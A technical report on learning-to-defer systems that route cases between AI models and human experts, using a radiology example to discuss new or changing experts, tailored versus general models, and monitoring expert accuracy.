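In medicine, the usual ethical basis for assigning patients at random is that doctors don't know which option is better. Exploration can meet this standard if the radiologist's 92% comes from records made before she retrained. If the hospital has good reason to believe the figure is still right, exploring would mean knowingly giving 35 patients a worse reading to benefit later ones. With films, the hospital can use practice readings instead of exploring on patients. The ethical question is harder when the expert has to examine or treat the patient to show what she can do.

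If exploration does affect patients, the operator can limit it to cases where the options are close and a mistake would be noticed in time to correct it. It should exclude patients with a suspected collapsed lung. The expected loss from exploring is also only a quarter as large when the gap between options is 1 point as when it is 4.

In criminal justice, detaining a defendant whom the court would normally release takes away his liberty and, because of selective labels, teaches the court almost nothing. Releasing someone whom it would normally detain does reveal an outcome, but puts other people at risk. It is more defensible to randomise which judge hears a case, as many courts already do, because every defendant still gets a judge's full decision. Letting a model decide whether to detain someone just to evaluate the model would be much harder to defend.

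### How quickly to forget

The policy also needs a rule for how long to use old results. Keeping them too long slows its response when an expert changes, but dropping them too soon leaves so few that chance errors can look like a change.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of hard films, the model is right on 75%, and the policy estimates her accuracy from her most recent readings. The table shows how often chance alone puts that estimate below 75%, and what happens if her accuracy suddenly falls to 70%.

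| Readings remembered | Chance of wrongly ranking her below the model | Readings before the policy switches after a real fall | Extra errors before it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | about 25 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 3% | about 100 | 5 |
| 800 | under 0.1% | about 400 | 20 |

In the last column, a short memory appears to do little harm, but the mistakes in the second column can last, because a policy that stops deferring to an expert gets no new observations of her performance. A policy that forgets quickly therefore also has to explore more.

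Tests on real time series suggest that forgetting old results often does more harm than good. Montreuil and colleagues tested several versions of LinUCB, a standard bandit method that favours options whose outcomes are uncertain. One version gradually discounts old results, and two others restart when they detect a change. The table shows their costs (lower is better).

| Data | Keeps all results | Discounts old results | Restarts (CUSUM detector) | Restarts (GLR detector) |
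|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 0.966 | 1.127 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Jena | 2.814 | 2.899 | 3.030 | 2.865 |
| Melbourne | 2.394 | 2.382 | 2.458 | 2.473 |

Discounting helped only in Melbourne, and only slightly, while restarting never helped. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, discounting helped on one of four data streams and restarting on none. Three of those streams come from the same places, so they add little independent evidence. Forecasting programs may also change less than people do.

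Discounting old results at the same rate for every expert also discounts those of experts who haven't changed. If the operator knows when an expert probably changed, such as when a radiologist returns from a year's leave, it can discount only her earlier results and keep everyone else's.

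## Can a policy work with an expert it has never seen?

A policy that learns from each result in turn starts with no information about a new radiologist and may need hundreds of films to estimate which ones she reads well. A locum may have left by then. Training a new policy requires even more of her answers, and a hospital that bought its system from a vendor may have no way to retrain it.

The hospital can, however, get a context set on her first morning. This is a small collection of her decisions on cases with known answers. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, suggest that a doctor could read some historical cases as a warm-up before her shift. At 30 to 90 seconds a film, 50 films would take her between 25 and 75 minutes.

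### What ten checked decisions reveal

Suppose the newcomer to the X-ray service reads ten hard films with known answers and gets nine right. Her score of 90% beats the model's 75%, but ten films are not much evidence. A standard remedy is to combine her results with a prior, a starting estimate based on other readers.

Suppose earlier radiologists in the department averaged 80% on hard films, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. A beta distribution with $a=8$ and $b=2$ describes this spread, and it counts for as much as ten extra films of which she got eight right. If she gets $k$ of $n$ films right, the new estimate is

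$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}=\frac{8+9}{10+10}=85\%$$

| Right out of ten | Estimated accuracy | 95% range | Chance she is worse than the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74–99% | 3% |
| 9 | 85% | 67–97% | 11% |
| 8 | 80% | 60–94% | 26% |
| 7 | 75% | 54–91% | 47% |

After nine right answers, her true accuracy could still be the original radiologist's 88% or the weaker replacement's 70%. If she read 100 hard films and got 90 right, the plausible range would narrow to 83–94%, but that is a lot of reading for one kind of film.

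With only ten films, the prior has as much influence as the newcomer's own answers. If she were a trainee, and earlier trainees had averaged 60% ($a=6$, $b=4$), the same nine right answers would give an estimate of 75%, equal to the model's accuracy. The operator therefore has to decide which group she resembles before it can learn much from her ten films.

### How L2D-Pop uses a context set

Tailor and colleagues' method, L2D-Pop, learns from data what experts are generally like, so nobody has to choose a prior by hand. It assumes that the newcomer comes from the same population as the experts in the training records. The researchers justify this assumption by arguing that radiologists who might work at one hospital have presumably had similar training and certification.

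The optimal deferral rule keeps its form, but the expert's chance of being right now depends on which expert, $e$, is available:

$$P(m=y\mid x,e)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the same for every expert, so the model's answers can stay as they are when staff change. Only the estimate on the left has to adapt, and L2D-Pop has two variants that adapt it in different ways.

In one variant, the developer first trains a policy for the average expert, with a loss that rewards deferral on each case in proportion to the share of experts who got it right, and then fine-tunes it for each newcomer with a few more training steps on her context set. The number of steps is hard to choose, because too few leave the policy close to the average and too many fit it to chance results on a handful of films. Tailor and colleagues also tried a technique that simulates the fine-tuning during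 training, but found it hard to keep both the model and the policy accurate.

The other variant needs no further training when someone arrives:

1. The developer collects decisions from several experts. They need not all have judged the same cases.
2. During training, the policy receives an expert's context set along with each new case. A network, the encoder, converts every past decision in the set into a list of numbers $r_b$, based on the case, the true answer and the expert's answer.
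3. The encoder combines these lists into a summary of the expert, and the policy uses the summary to decide whether to defer the new case to her.
4. When a newcomer arrives, the operator supplies her context set. The network's parameters do not change.

The simplest summary is a plain average, in which all $B$ past decisions count equally. The attention version instead computes a new summary for each case:

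$$\psi(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\alpha_b(x)\,r_b$$

The weights $\alpha_b(x)$ add up to 1 and are larger for past cases that resemble $x$. If the new film shows a wrist, the radiologist's earlier wrist films count most. This can reveal that a radiologist who is mediocre overall reads wrists very well, but if her context set contains only three wrist films, the conclusion depends mainly on those three.

The variants also behave differently if the newcomer has no context set. Fine-tuning leaves the policy set for the average expert. In a test of the encoder variant, the model kept nearly 99% of cases instead of deferring them. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but it could reduce accuracy in the X-ray service. If the newcomer were as good as her predecessor, leaving her out would mean 39 fewer correct readings per thousand films, and the service would collect no decisions that could reveal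 the mistake.

### How much better is it than a policy for the average expert?

Suppose half the radiologists who might join the service get 88% of hard films right and the other half get 70%. The average is 79%, so a policy designed for the average expert sends the hard films to whoever joins. If a weaker radiologist joins, the service gets 15 fewer films right per thousand than if the model had read the hard ones. Averaged over both kinds of radiologist, the loss is 7.5 per thousand.

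A policy with perfect information would avoid that whole loss. A policy that saw ten checked decisions from each radiologist would do best to defer only to those who got at least eight right. It would still defer to 38% of the weaker radiologists and turn away 11% of the stronger ones, for an average loss of about 5. Seeing ten decisions therefore avoids only a third of the loss that perfect information would.

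Tailor and colleagues tested L2D-Pop against an average-expert policy, first on made-up data with three simulated experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The model could do no better than chance on one group of cases. With a context set of 60 decisions, L2D-Pop deferred that whole group to the best expert and never deferred to the worst. The average-expert policy treated both experts alike, so it deferred too little to the best and too much to the worst.

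The next experiments used images of everyday objects, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each simulated expert was perfect on one category of object or lesion, or on five categories of sign. On the other categories, the expert knew the answer with probability $p$ and otherwise guessed. The context sets contained 50 images, or 140 for skin lesions. L2D-Pop's advantage was largest when $p$ was 0.1 and shrank as $p$ rose to 0.95 and the experts became nearly identical. The encoder did better than fine-tuning when the experts were most varied. If a department's radiologists are much alike, tailoring the policy matters little.

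But $p$ changes the experts' skill as well as how much they differ. With ten categories of object, an expert labels about 27% of images correctly when $p=0.1$ and 96% when $p=0.95$. When $p$ is low, a policy that uses only the experts' average accuracy gains little by deferring, whereas L2D-Pop can identify the one category that an expert always gets right. The results show that context sets help with narrow specialists, but not how much they would help with experts who varied just as much but were all fairly good.

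The test of unfamiliar experts was also mild. Five of the ten experts in the evaluation were new, and the other five had been in the training records, so about half of the results came from familiar experts.

To isolate the effect of attention, Tailor and colleagues ran another experiment in which they merged 100 object categories into 20 larger ones and made each expert reliable on only some of the original categories within a larger one. An expert might recognise maples but not oaks, while the records labelled both as trees. Attention improved accuracy over the plain average, and by a larger margin over fine-tuning. An operator could face the same problem if a hospital's records list only "fracture" and its radiologists differ in which bones they read accurately.

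### Experts unlike those in training

L2D-Pop's assumption fails if the newcomer comes from a different population, such as a hospital where radiologists have other strengths. In *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods struggled to generalise. The current version of the paper, renamed *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* and published at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, attributes this to how these methods represent the possible answers.

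L2D-Pop's encoder gives each answer a fixed position in its input. Suppose position 1 stands for fractures and position 2 for lung nodules, and all the radiologists who deserved deferral in the training records excelled at fractures. The policy can then learn to defer when the expert's record looks strong in position 1. If a newcomer excels at nodules instead, her strength appears in position 2, which was never linked to successful deferral in training. The policy could then send her no films, even if she would be just as useful to the service.

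The best rule does not depend on position in this way. If the names of two diagnoses were swapped everywhere, in the true answers, the model's output and the expert's answers, the two values the rule compares would stay the same. The paper proves that its new design, Identity-Free Deferral, has this property and that encoders like L2D-Pop's generally do not.

Papernotes' *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, a summary of the paper, explains the design. For each possible diagnosis, it makes the same kind of estimate as in the ten-film example, with a beta prior and the expert's checked decisions. For each new case, it then picks out the model's most likely diagnosis and the expert's strongest one, and gives the policy six numbers about them. Here is a made-up case:

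| | Model's most likely diagnosis | Expert's strongest diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in it | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Expert's estimated accuracy on it | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The policy isn't given the names of the diagnoses, so it treats a fracture specialist and a nodule specialist the same way if their six numbers match. Those numbers are still enough to justify deferring. If the expert's accuracy depends only on the true diagnosis, she is right with probability at least $0.55\times0.60+0.35\times0.90=0.645$, compared with 0.55 for the model.

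The training also needs fewer expert answers. The loss rewards deferral when the true diagnosis is the one the expert is estimated to be best at, whether or not she got that training case right. The size of the reward is her estimated accuracy minus a multiple of its standard deviation. For the newcomer with nine right out of ten, subtracting one standard deviation would reduce the estimate from 85% to 77%. According to Papernotes, the policy defers too often without this adjustment.

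On a collection of 11,959 blood-cell images, the method used 120 answers per expert, whereas standard L2D-Pop needs each expert's answer on every training image. Using fewer answers may have a drawback, because the reward covers only one diagnosis per expert. A radiologist who beats the model on several diagnoses could receive too few of those cases.

The table shows the team's accuracy averaged over different amounts of deferral, with the better of two L2D-Pop versions for comparison. The medical results, from Papernotes, use simulated experts whose accuracy varied a lot between diagnoses. The photograph results, from Wizwand's benchmark table *Learning to Defer on ImageNet 16H OOD*, use real people's labels for photographs with added visual noise.

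| Images | Experts | Identity-Free Deferral | L2D-Pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Similar to training | 80% | 78% |
| Skin lesions | Unlike training | 77% | 73% |
| Blood cells | Similar to training | 81% | 78% |
| Blood cells | Unlike training | 80% | 74% |
| Photographs, least noise | Unlike training | 76% | 74% |
| Photographs, medium noise | Unlike training | 71% | 68% |
| Photographs, most noise | Unlike training | 66% | 63% |

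When unfamiliar kinds of expert replaced familiar ones, Identity-Free Deferral lost 3 points on skin lesions and 1 on blood cells, while L2D-Pop lost 5 and 4. This fits the explanation about fixed positions, although the methods also differ in how they train. When experts' accuracy was steadier across diagnoses, Identity-Free Deferral's lead on unfamiliar skin-lesion experts was only 2 points (86% against 84%), according to Wizwand's *Learning to Defer on HAM10000 OOD*. Its lead of 2 to 3 points with real people's labels suggests that the advantage doesn't depend entirely on how the researchers built their simulated experts.

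Identity-Free Deferral makes one estimate of an expert's skill for each diagnosis, so it can't represent differences within a diagnosis. If a radiologist finds large nodules but misses small ones, it still has a single estimate for nodules, whereas L2D-Pop's attention could in principle separate the two. The proof for Identity-Free Deferral also covers only a consistent renaming of the diagnoses, and a real newcomer may differ from earlier staff in less regular ways.

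Finding an expert's strongest diagnosis can itself take a lot of data. The paper guarantees that the estimate is right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the context set contains at least

$$n\;\geq\;\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

cases of each of the $K$ diagnoses, where $\Delta$ is her lead on the strongest diagnosis over the next. With eight types of blood cell and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 128 cases of each type for a lead of 30 points, and more than 1,100 for a lead of 10. The 120 answers per expert work out at 15 of each type if evenly divided. Guarantees like this are cautious, and the method evidently works with less, but at 15 cases per type it will often pick the wrong strength for an expert whose accuracies are close together.

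### Training with few expert decisions

L2D-Pop needs only a small context set from the newcomer, but training it takes many decisions from earlier experts. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, generate most of these decisions artificially:

1. A network learns from each expert's few real decisions to predict whether she will be right on a given image.
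2. It then practises on images she never judged. When it is at least 95% confident about a mildly altered image, it takes its own prediction as correct and learns to repeat it on a heavily distorted copy.
3. The trained network predicts whether each expert would be right on every image in the collection. If the prediction is "right", the generated answer is the true one. If it is "wrong", the generated answer is a random wrong one.
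4. L2D-Pop trains on the generated answers.

Ramgolam and colleagues report that the resulting policy quickly approaches the performance of one trained on all the experts' true answers. But the simulated experts in their test were unusually easy to predict. Each was always right on eight of ten categories and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per category is enough to determine an expert's skill, and even the smallest training sets had two.

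With less extreme experts, step 3 could do serious harm because it turns every probability into a yes or no. Suppose the network can't predict which hard films a radiologist will misread, and correctly estimates her chance of being right at 88% on all of them. It then marks her as right on all 300, and does the same for the replacement who is right on 70%. A policy trained on these answers would treat both women as perfect and send them the hard films, although the model is better than the replacement. Drawing each "right" or "wrong" at random with the estimated probabilities would preserve the difference between the two women.

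The network can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it becomes confident for the wrong reason after seeing 20 decisions, step 2 spreads the error across thousands of images. The generated training data also contains randomly scattered errors, while a real radiologist may repeatedly mistake one condition for another, so her context set could look unlike the data used for training.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a deferral method that requires no policy training. It uses conformal prediction, which lists the answers the model can't rule out at a chosen error rate. When the list leaves a case ambiguous, the method chooses the expert best suited to settle it, using a score based on a small assessment set for each expert. Adding a new expert therefore means adding one more assessment set. In two tests with several experts, the method needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than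 learned policies and was about as accurate or better. The paper leaves changes in an expert's performance to future work.

### From a warm-up to the real queue

In most of these experiments, the "new expert" is a formula with different settings, and it answers as well in its context set as on the cases the policy later defers. The people who labelled the noisy photographs made real mistakes, but nobody deferred cases to them, so their labels can't show whether a new expert's answers in the context set predict how well she will work under a deferral policy.

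There is reason to expect a newcomer to perform differently in a warm-up on historical films than at work. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, and the warm-up resembles the laboratory session. The newcomer knows the films are a test, she is fresh, and she may see far more or far less disease than in her real queue. An operator could reduce the mismatch by choosing the kinds of films the policy defers, in similar proportions, and showing her the same messages about the AI that she will see at work. But if the context set contains only those kinds of films, it can't show whether she also reads routine films better than the model.

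A context set also contains only past decisions, and L2D-Pop still relies on a newcomer's abilities staying fixed after she arrives. Tailor and colleagues recommend using recent decisions, and name experts who change after training as the natural next step for research. The operator could replace old decisions with new ones without retraining, but the newcomer would need to do practice readings to update her record on films the model handles itself.

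## Should the model be tailored to particular experts or built to work with anyone?

A context set helps the policy choose between a newcomer and the model, but it doesn't improve the model. If training has left the model weak on the cases the newcomer's predecessor handled, the policy may have no good option for those cases. Joint training can produce such a model by design, because the weakness does no harm while the predecessor stays.

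### How the model comes to depend on the expert

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, set out to train models for the cases that people find difficult. During training, their policy $r(x)$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can split a case between the model and the expert. In this report's notation, the loss on one case is

$$\ell\big(y,\;r(x)\,m+(1-r(x))\,h(x)\big)+c\,r(x)$$

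Here $\ell$ is an ordinary training loss, $h(x)$ is the model's set of probabilities for the possible answers, $m$ assigns probability 1 to the expert's answer, and $c$ is the cost of consulting her. If $r(x)=0.9$ on a film she reads correctly, the combined prediction gives the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.9, even if the model is completely wrong. Correcting the model on that film would barely reduce the loss, so training mostly improves the model on other films.

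Tailoring the model to particular experts affects accuracy only if the model can't predict well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with no limit on the model's complexity, the best model is the same for any expert, because it gives the most likely answer on every case. With a small model or little training data, joint training makes the model less accurate on the cases it leaves to the expert, and only retraining the model can restore that accuracy.

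### When does tailoring pay?

Suppose the X-ray service can choose between two models. The general one is right on 96% of routine films and 75% of hard ones, as before. The tailored one, trained jointly with the original radiologist, is right on 97% of routine films and 60% of hard ones. The table gives the team's accuracy with the best routing in each situation.

| Who is available | Tailored model | General model |
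|---|---|---|
| Original expert, right on 88% of hard films | 94.3% | 93.6% |
| Replacement, right on 70% of hard films | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| Nobody | 85.9% | 89.7% |

With the original expert, tailoring adds 7 correct readings per thousand films. With the replacement, it loses 8, because the general model would read the hard films better than she does and the tailored one can't. If the two experts share the work and the original is present for a share $p$ of the time, tailoring pays when

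$$7p>8(1-p)$$

which means more than about 53% of the time. Days without any expert count for much more. Each one loses 38 correct readings per thousand films, enough to cancel the gain from more than five days with the original expert.

The result also depends on how good the replacement is. If she were right on more than about 73% of the hard films, the tailored model would be better with her too. A model tailored to one person can therefore remain the better choice after that person leaves, as long as the replacement is good enough at the same cases.

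The 53% figure also depends on the operator knowing how good each expert is and changing the routing accordingly. If the operator leaves the old routing in place, the general model's team gets 88.2% with the replacement, and the tailored model's team does better with both experts. If the operator judges each expert from ten checked decisions, the general model's team averages 93.2% with the original expert and 89.1% with the replacement. Tailoring is then the better choice if the original expert is present more than about 17% of the time.

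### How much has tailoring gained in experiments?

Wilder and colleagues used answers from real people to compare joint training with training the model first. In one task, volunteers sorted galaxies into five types. In the other, pathologists working under time pressure looked for breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. The table shows how much joint training reduced the team's loss, which combines errors with a penalty for consulting people. The figures are for the method that estimates whether a person's answer is worth the penalty, and are averaged over a range of penalties.

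| Size of the model | Galaxies | Lymph nodes | Lymph nodes, missed cancers count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Two layers, 20 units | – | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | – | – |

The gain shrank as the models grew, and on the lymph nodes it almost disappeared. Counting missed cancers double restored some of the gain, since a model that can't avoid every error benefits from avoiding the worst ones. The differences on the galaxies were all statistically significant, but only 127 slides had pathologists' answers, so some of the differences on those could be due to chance.

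The jointly trained models specialised. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. A separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained one got every slide right. But the jointly trained model made more errors on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. On one type of galaxy, the jointly trained model made more errors than the separately trained one when working alone, but fewer when people could help.

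These models were not tailored to individuals, however. Each human answer came from a single volunteer or from a pathologist sampled from a panel, so the models learned weaknesses that were common in the group. Such a model could keep working after one pathologist left if her successor had similar weaknesses.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, analysed why the gain depends on the size of the model. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a type of model can sort into two groups in every possible way. Let $d_h$ be the complexity of the model and $d_r$ that of the policy. For yes-or-no questions, they consider the data and expert for which two-stage training does worst compared with joint training, and prove that the gap $\Delta$ in team error satisfies

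$$\frac{1}{d_h+1}\;\leq\;\Delta\;\leq\;\frac{d_r}{d_h}$$

when the types of model and policy are those, at the given complexity, that keep the gap smallest. A model that draws a straight boundary through ten measurements has $d_h=11$, so the worst-case gap is at least 8 percentage points. If the model's complexity is 10,000 and the policy's is 100, the gap can be kept to 1 point. But the upper limit says nothing useful if the policy is as complex as the model, which may well be the case when they share a network.

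Joint training's lead also shrank as they enlarged the model in their image test, where a simulated expert was perfect on half the categories and guessed on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag, using fairly large networks and simulated experts, found modest gains from joint training of about 1 point on images in ten categories and 1.6 points on images in a hundred, while the methods were nearly tied on offensive tweets. Even these gains may not come from specialisation, because the two-stage method had to train two networks instead of one, which is a disadvantage when data are limited.

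### Joint training with a whole department

A model can be trained jointly with many experts to avoid depending on one of them, but Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that the standard loss makes the model worse as the number of experts grows. With one expert, each possible answer's share is divided by 1 plus that expert's chance of being right, but with several it is divided by 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances.

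On a hard film, one diagnosis might have a 75% chance of being right and the other 25%. The two diagnoses' shares differ by 0.27 with one expert who is right 88% of the time, but by only 0.06 with eight such experts, so small errors in training can easily put the wrong diagnosis first.

Liu and colleagues simulated specialists in different dog breeds and tested them on photographs. Increasing the number of specialists from 4 to 20 raised the team's error from 42.7% to 48.0%, although adding people can't make the best possible team worse. The researchers also used real annotators' labels for microscope images. On images of collagen fibres, the error rose from 15.2% with 2 annotators to 16.7% with 8.

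Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards deferral in each case only to the expert the network currently scores highest among those who were right, so the divisor can never exceed 2. With PiCCE, as experts were added, error fell slightly on the photographs, from 42.1% to 41.3%, and from 15.2% to 13.4% on the collagen images. On images of colon tissue, adding annotators still made the team worse, but less so than with the standard loss.

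Unlike specialisation, the standard loss weakens the model without giving the team anything in return. An operator whose jointly trained model does badly on deferred cases therefore shouldn't assume that this was a worthwhile trade. Liu and colleagues compared only joint methods, so their results don't show that PiCCE would beat a general model with a separately trained policy.

*Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, by Mao, Mohri and colleagues, provides such a policy and proves that training it with their losses leads to the right assignments in the limit. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) attributes the growth of two-stage methods to large pre-trained models. These models also benefit least from being tailored to particular experts.

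### Four ways to prepare for a change of expert

A model tailored to one expert needs many of her decisions on cases with known answers, which are expensive to collect, as *Who Should Predict?* (2023) notes. The model fails when she is away or is replaced by someone who handles her cases less well.

A tailored model's score is also of little use to the people who handle deferred cases, as Leitão and colleagues point out. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment, showing people the model's prediction on deferred cases helped only if the model was right on more than about 63% of them. By that standard, showing predictions on hard films would help with the general X-ray model, which is right on 75% of them, but do harm with the tailored one, which is right on 60%.

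Charusaie and colleagues suggest a way to tailor a system to each radiologist at a new hospital using fewer answers from her. Their algorithm keeps a list of possible patterns in her errors and asks her only about cases on which those patterns disagree. Each answer rules some of them out. In theory, each halving of the remaining error takes roughly a fixed number of extra answers, whereas with randomly chosen cases it multiplies the total number of answers needed by about four. But the proof assumes that the film alone determines whether she will be right, which is unlikely for a real radiologist, and their test used simple artificial data.

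A pooled design models the average expert, so it needs decisions from several people but no record of who made each one. It works only if those people have similar strengths and weaknesses, which may have been true of the pathologists.

A policy like L2D-Pop can work with whoever is on duty because it adjusts to each expert's context set, a few of her decisions that have been checked. It also needs records from many identified experts. It fails if a newcomer is unlike those earlier experts or if her context set is misleading.

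**The worst case.** Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train a program to cooperate with partners it has never met. Instead of giving every training partner equal weight, they solve

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\beta}\;U(\pi,\beta)$$

where $\pi$ is the program's policy, $\beta$ is the mix of partners and $U$ is the expected score. Training alternately shifts the mix towards partners with whom the program does badly and improves the program for that mix. The solution guarantees a minimum score for any mix of the training partners. In simulated games, including a cooking task, it was more robust than training with equal weights. The partners were all programs, and none of the experiments involved deferral.

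This design needs a set of plausible partners and a definition of the worst case. Suppose the X-ray policy must work with either the original expert or the replacement, with no information about who is on duty. If it maximises the lowest accuracy across the two, it never defers, because the replacement is less accurate than the general model. The service then loses 3.9 points of accuracy whenever the original expert is on duty.

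Villin and colleagues also consider minimising the largest regret, which here is the shortfall from the best policy for whichever expert is on duty. The policy that does this defers about 72% of the hard films, chosen at random, and falls about 1.1 points short with either expert.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) applies worst-case reasoning to routing between people and an algorithm, but the uncertainty is about past decisions, not future staff. Suppose ordinary reweighting would count each treated patient four times. Because people may have used unrecorded information, the method allows the weight $W$ to take any value in the range

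$$1+\frac{4-1}{\Gamma}\;\leq\;W\;\leq\;1+\Gamma\,(4-1)$$

and chooses the routing with the best worst case. With $\Gamma=2$, the weight can be anywhere from 2.5 to 7. A larger $\Gamma$ allows for more unrecorded information and makes the policy more cautious.

The next table shows the four designs applied to the X-ray service. All but the first use the general model, and the third assesses each expert using ten checked decisions.

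| Design | Original expert | Replacement | Equal time with each | Nobody available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, tailored model | 94.3% | 88.9% | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| Average expert | 93.6% | 88.2% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| Whoever is on duty | 93.2% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| Highest worst-case accuracy | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 92.5% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 89.7% |

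The tailored model does best when the two experts share the work equally, even though it was trained for only one of them. It sends the hard films to whichever expert is available, which is the right choice with either one because the model reads those films badly. It does worst when nobody is available.

### The case for tailoring

Tailoring makes most sense for a stable team with reliable cover for absences. It also suits services whose models have to be small, since Wilder and colleagues' one-layer models gained the most from joint training. *Who Should Predict?* notes that linear models are easier to interpret, which can be crucial in deferral, but an operator who chooses one for that reason accepts limited capacity.

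The expert's advantage should also be large and likely to remain after she leaves. If a radiologist reads certain films better because her job gives her access to the patient's history, her successor will probably have the same advantage, but one that comes from a rare personal skill may be lost when she leaves. An operator could therefore tailor the model to strengths that several experts share and leave individual differences to the policy, which is easier to retrain.

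An operator that can maintain two models doesn't have to choose. The X-ray service could use the tailored model while the original radiologist is on duty (94.3%) and the general one when she is away (89.7%). It would need only a duty roster to know when to switch. But it would have to test and maintain both models, and if a hospital buys its model from a vendor, the vendor may not offer a second.

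## How can an operator detect a change in its experts and respond?

An operator can tell from a duty roster when one radiologist replaces another. But to detect that a radiologist who stays has become less accurate, more accurate or more inclined to follow the model, the operator needs a record of each decision and the correct answers for a sample of them.

Professional guidance has only begun to deal with this. The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its council had approved a first practice parameter for AI in imaging. Under the text put to the council, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, practices should set up a governance group, record which version of each model is in use, and define in advance when they would withdraw one. But the text defines drift as a gradual decline in the AI model, which leaves out changes in the radiologists.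 The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

### What to record

| Recorded for each case | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Who decided, and who else was on duty | A change in one person from a change of staff |
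| What the AI showed her before she answered, and the model's version | A change in skill from a reaction to the AI |
| Time of day, cases read since her last break, cases waiting | Lasting decline from tiredness or hurry |
| The deferral score, the cutoff, and whether the rule, a random check or a person's override sent the case to her | A change in her accuracy from a change in which cases she gets |
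| Her first answer, and the source and date of the true answer | Independent evidence from a colleague's opinion or her own report |

Operators tend not to record why each case was routed as it was, and nobody can reconstruct the reason after the cutoff has moved. Without that record, the operator can't identify the randomly assigned cases, which are the only ones that fairly represent their type.

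### How team accuracy can hide a decline

Suppose a new clinic sends the X-ray service mostly routine films, so hard films fall from 30% to 10% of its work. If the radiologist's accuracy on hard films drops from 88% to 72% at the same time, the team still gets 93.6% of films right, even though she is now less accurate than the model on the films she receives.

The case mix often shifts. Among the radiologists that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the AI was introduced to 75% afterwards. Comparing overall accuracy in the two periods would have mixed the effect of the AI with that of different patients.

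The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each type of case and, if the operator wants one number, to combine the results using a fixed mix. With the original 70:30 mix, the service above scores

$$0.7\times96\%+0.3\times72\%=88.8\%$$

which reveals the decline.

Dividing cases into too many types creates false alarms. If an operator runs a separate 5% test on each of ten types, it has a 40% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. It is probably better to watch a few types where the expert is only slightly better than the model or a mistake would be serious.

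### Two kinds of random check

The first kind is a form of exploration. The operator also sends an expert a small random share of the cases that the model decides, but can still act on the model's answer. In the second kind, someone independent verifies a random share of all decisions, whether the model or an expert made them.

The person checking should not know the model's answer. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians' accuracy on patients the model had assessed wrongly fell from 38.6% before they saw its assessment to 29.9% after. A checker who sees the answer will therefore miss some of the errors the check is meant to find. The check cases should also arrive unmarked in the ordinary queue, since people may read a case more carefully, or less carefully, when they know it's a check.

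Cases on which everyone agrees need checking too. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, make this point about AI "judges", models that grade the output of other AI systems, but it applies equally to two radiologists who overlook the same fracture. In their example, a judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes. The judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. With that same 90% agreement, the judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only those five.

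Evidence suggests that an AI judge would be a poor independent verifier, though using one would save a lot of expert time. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a paediatrics evaluation in which AI judges, asked for a pass or a fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Random checks also find few missed diagnoses when disease is rare. Only 10 of the service's 700 routine films show the abnormality, so a 5% check would include one such film for every 2,000 the service reads. Gan and Gan suggest planting cases with known errors among ordinary ones. They calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would estimate $d'$, a person's ability to tell the two apart, with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to reveal a large loss of skill but not a small one. The operator should analyse planted cases separately from the random sample, because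 planted cases don't show how often errors occur in real work.

### How many verified cases does it take?

Suppose the radiologist's accuracy on hard films was $p_0$ and has fallen to $p_1$. The operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall. The approximate number of verified films is

$$n=\left[\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right]^2$$

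The last column below assumes that the service verifies 10% of her hard films, or 30 for every 1,000 films it reads.

| What the operator wants to establish | Verified hard films | Films the service reads meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A fall from 88% to 70% | 27 | 900 |
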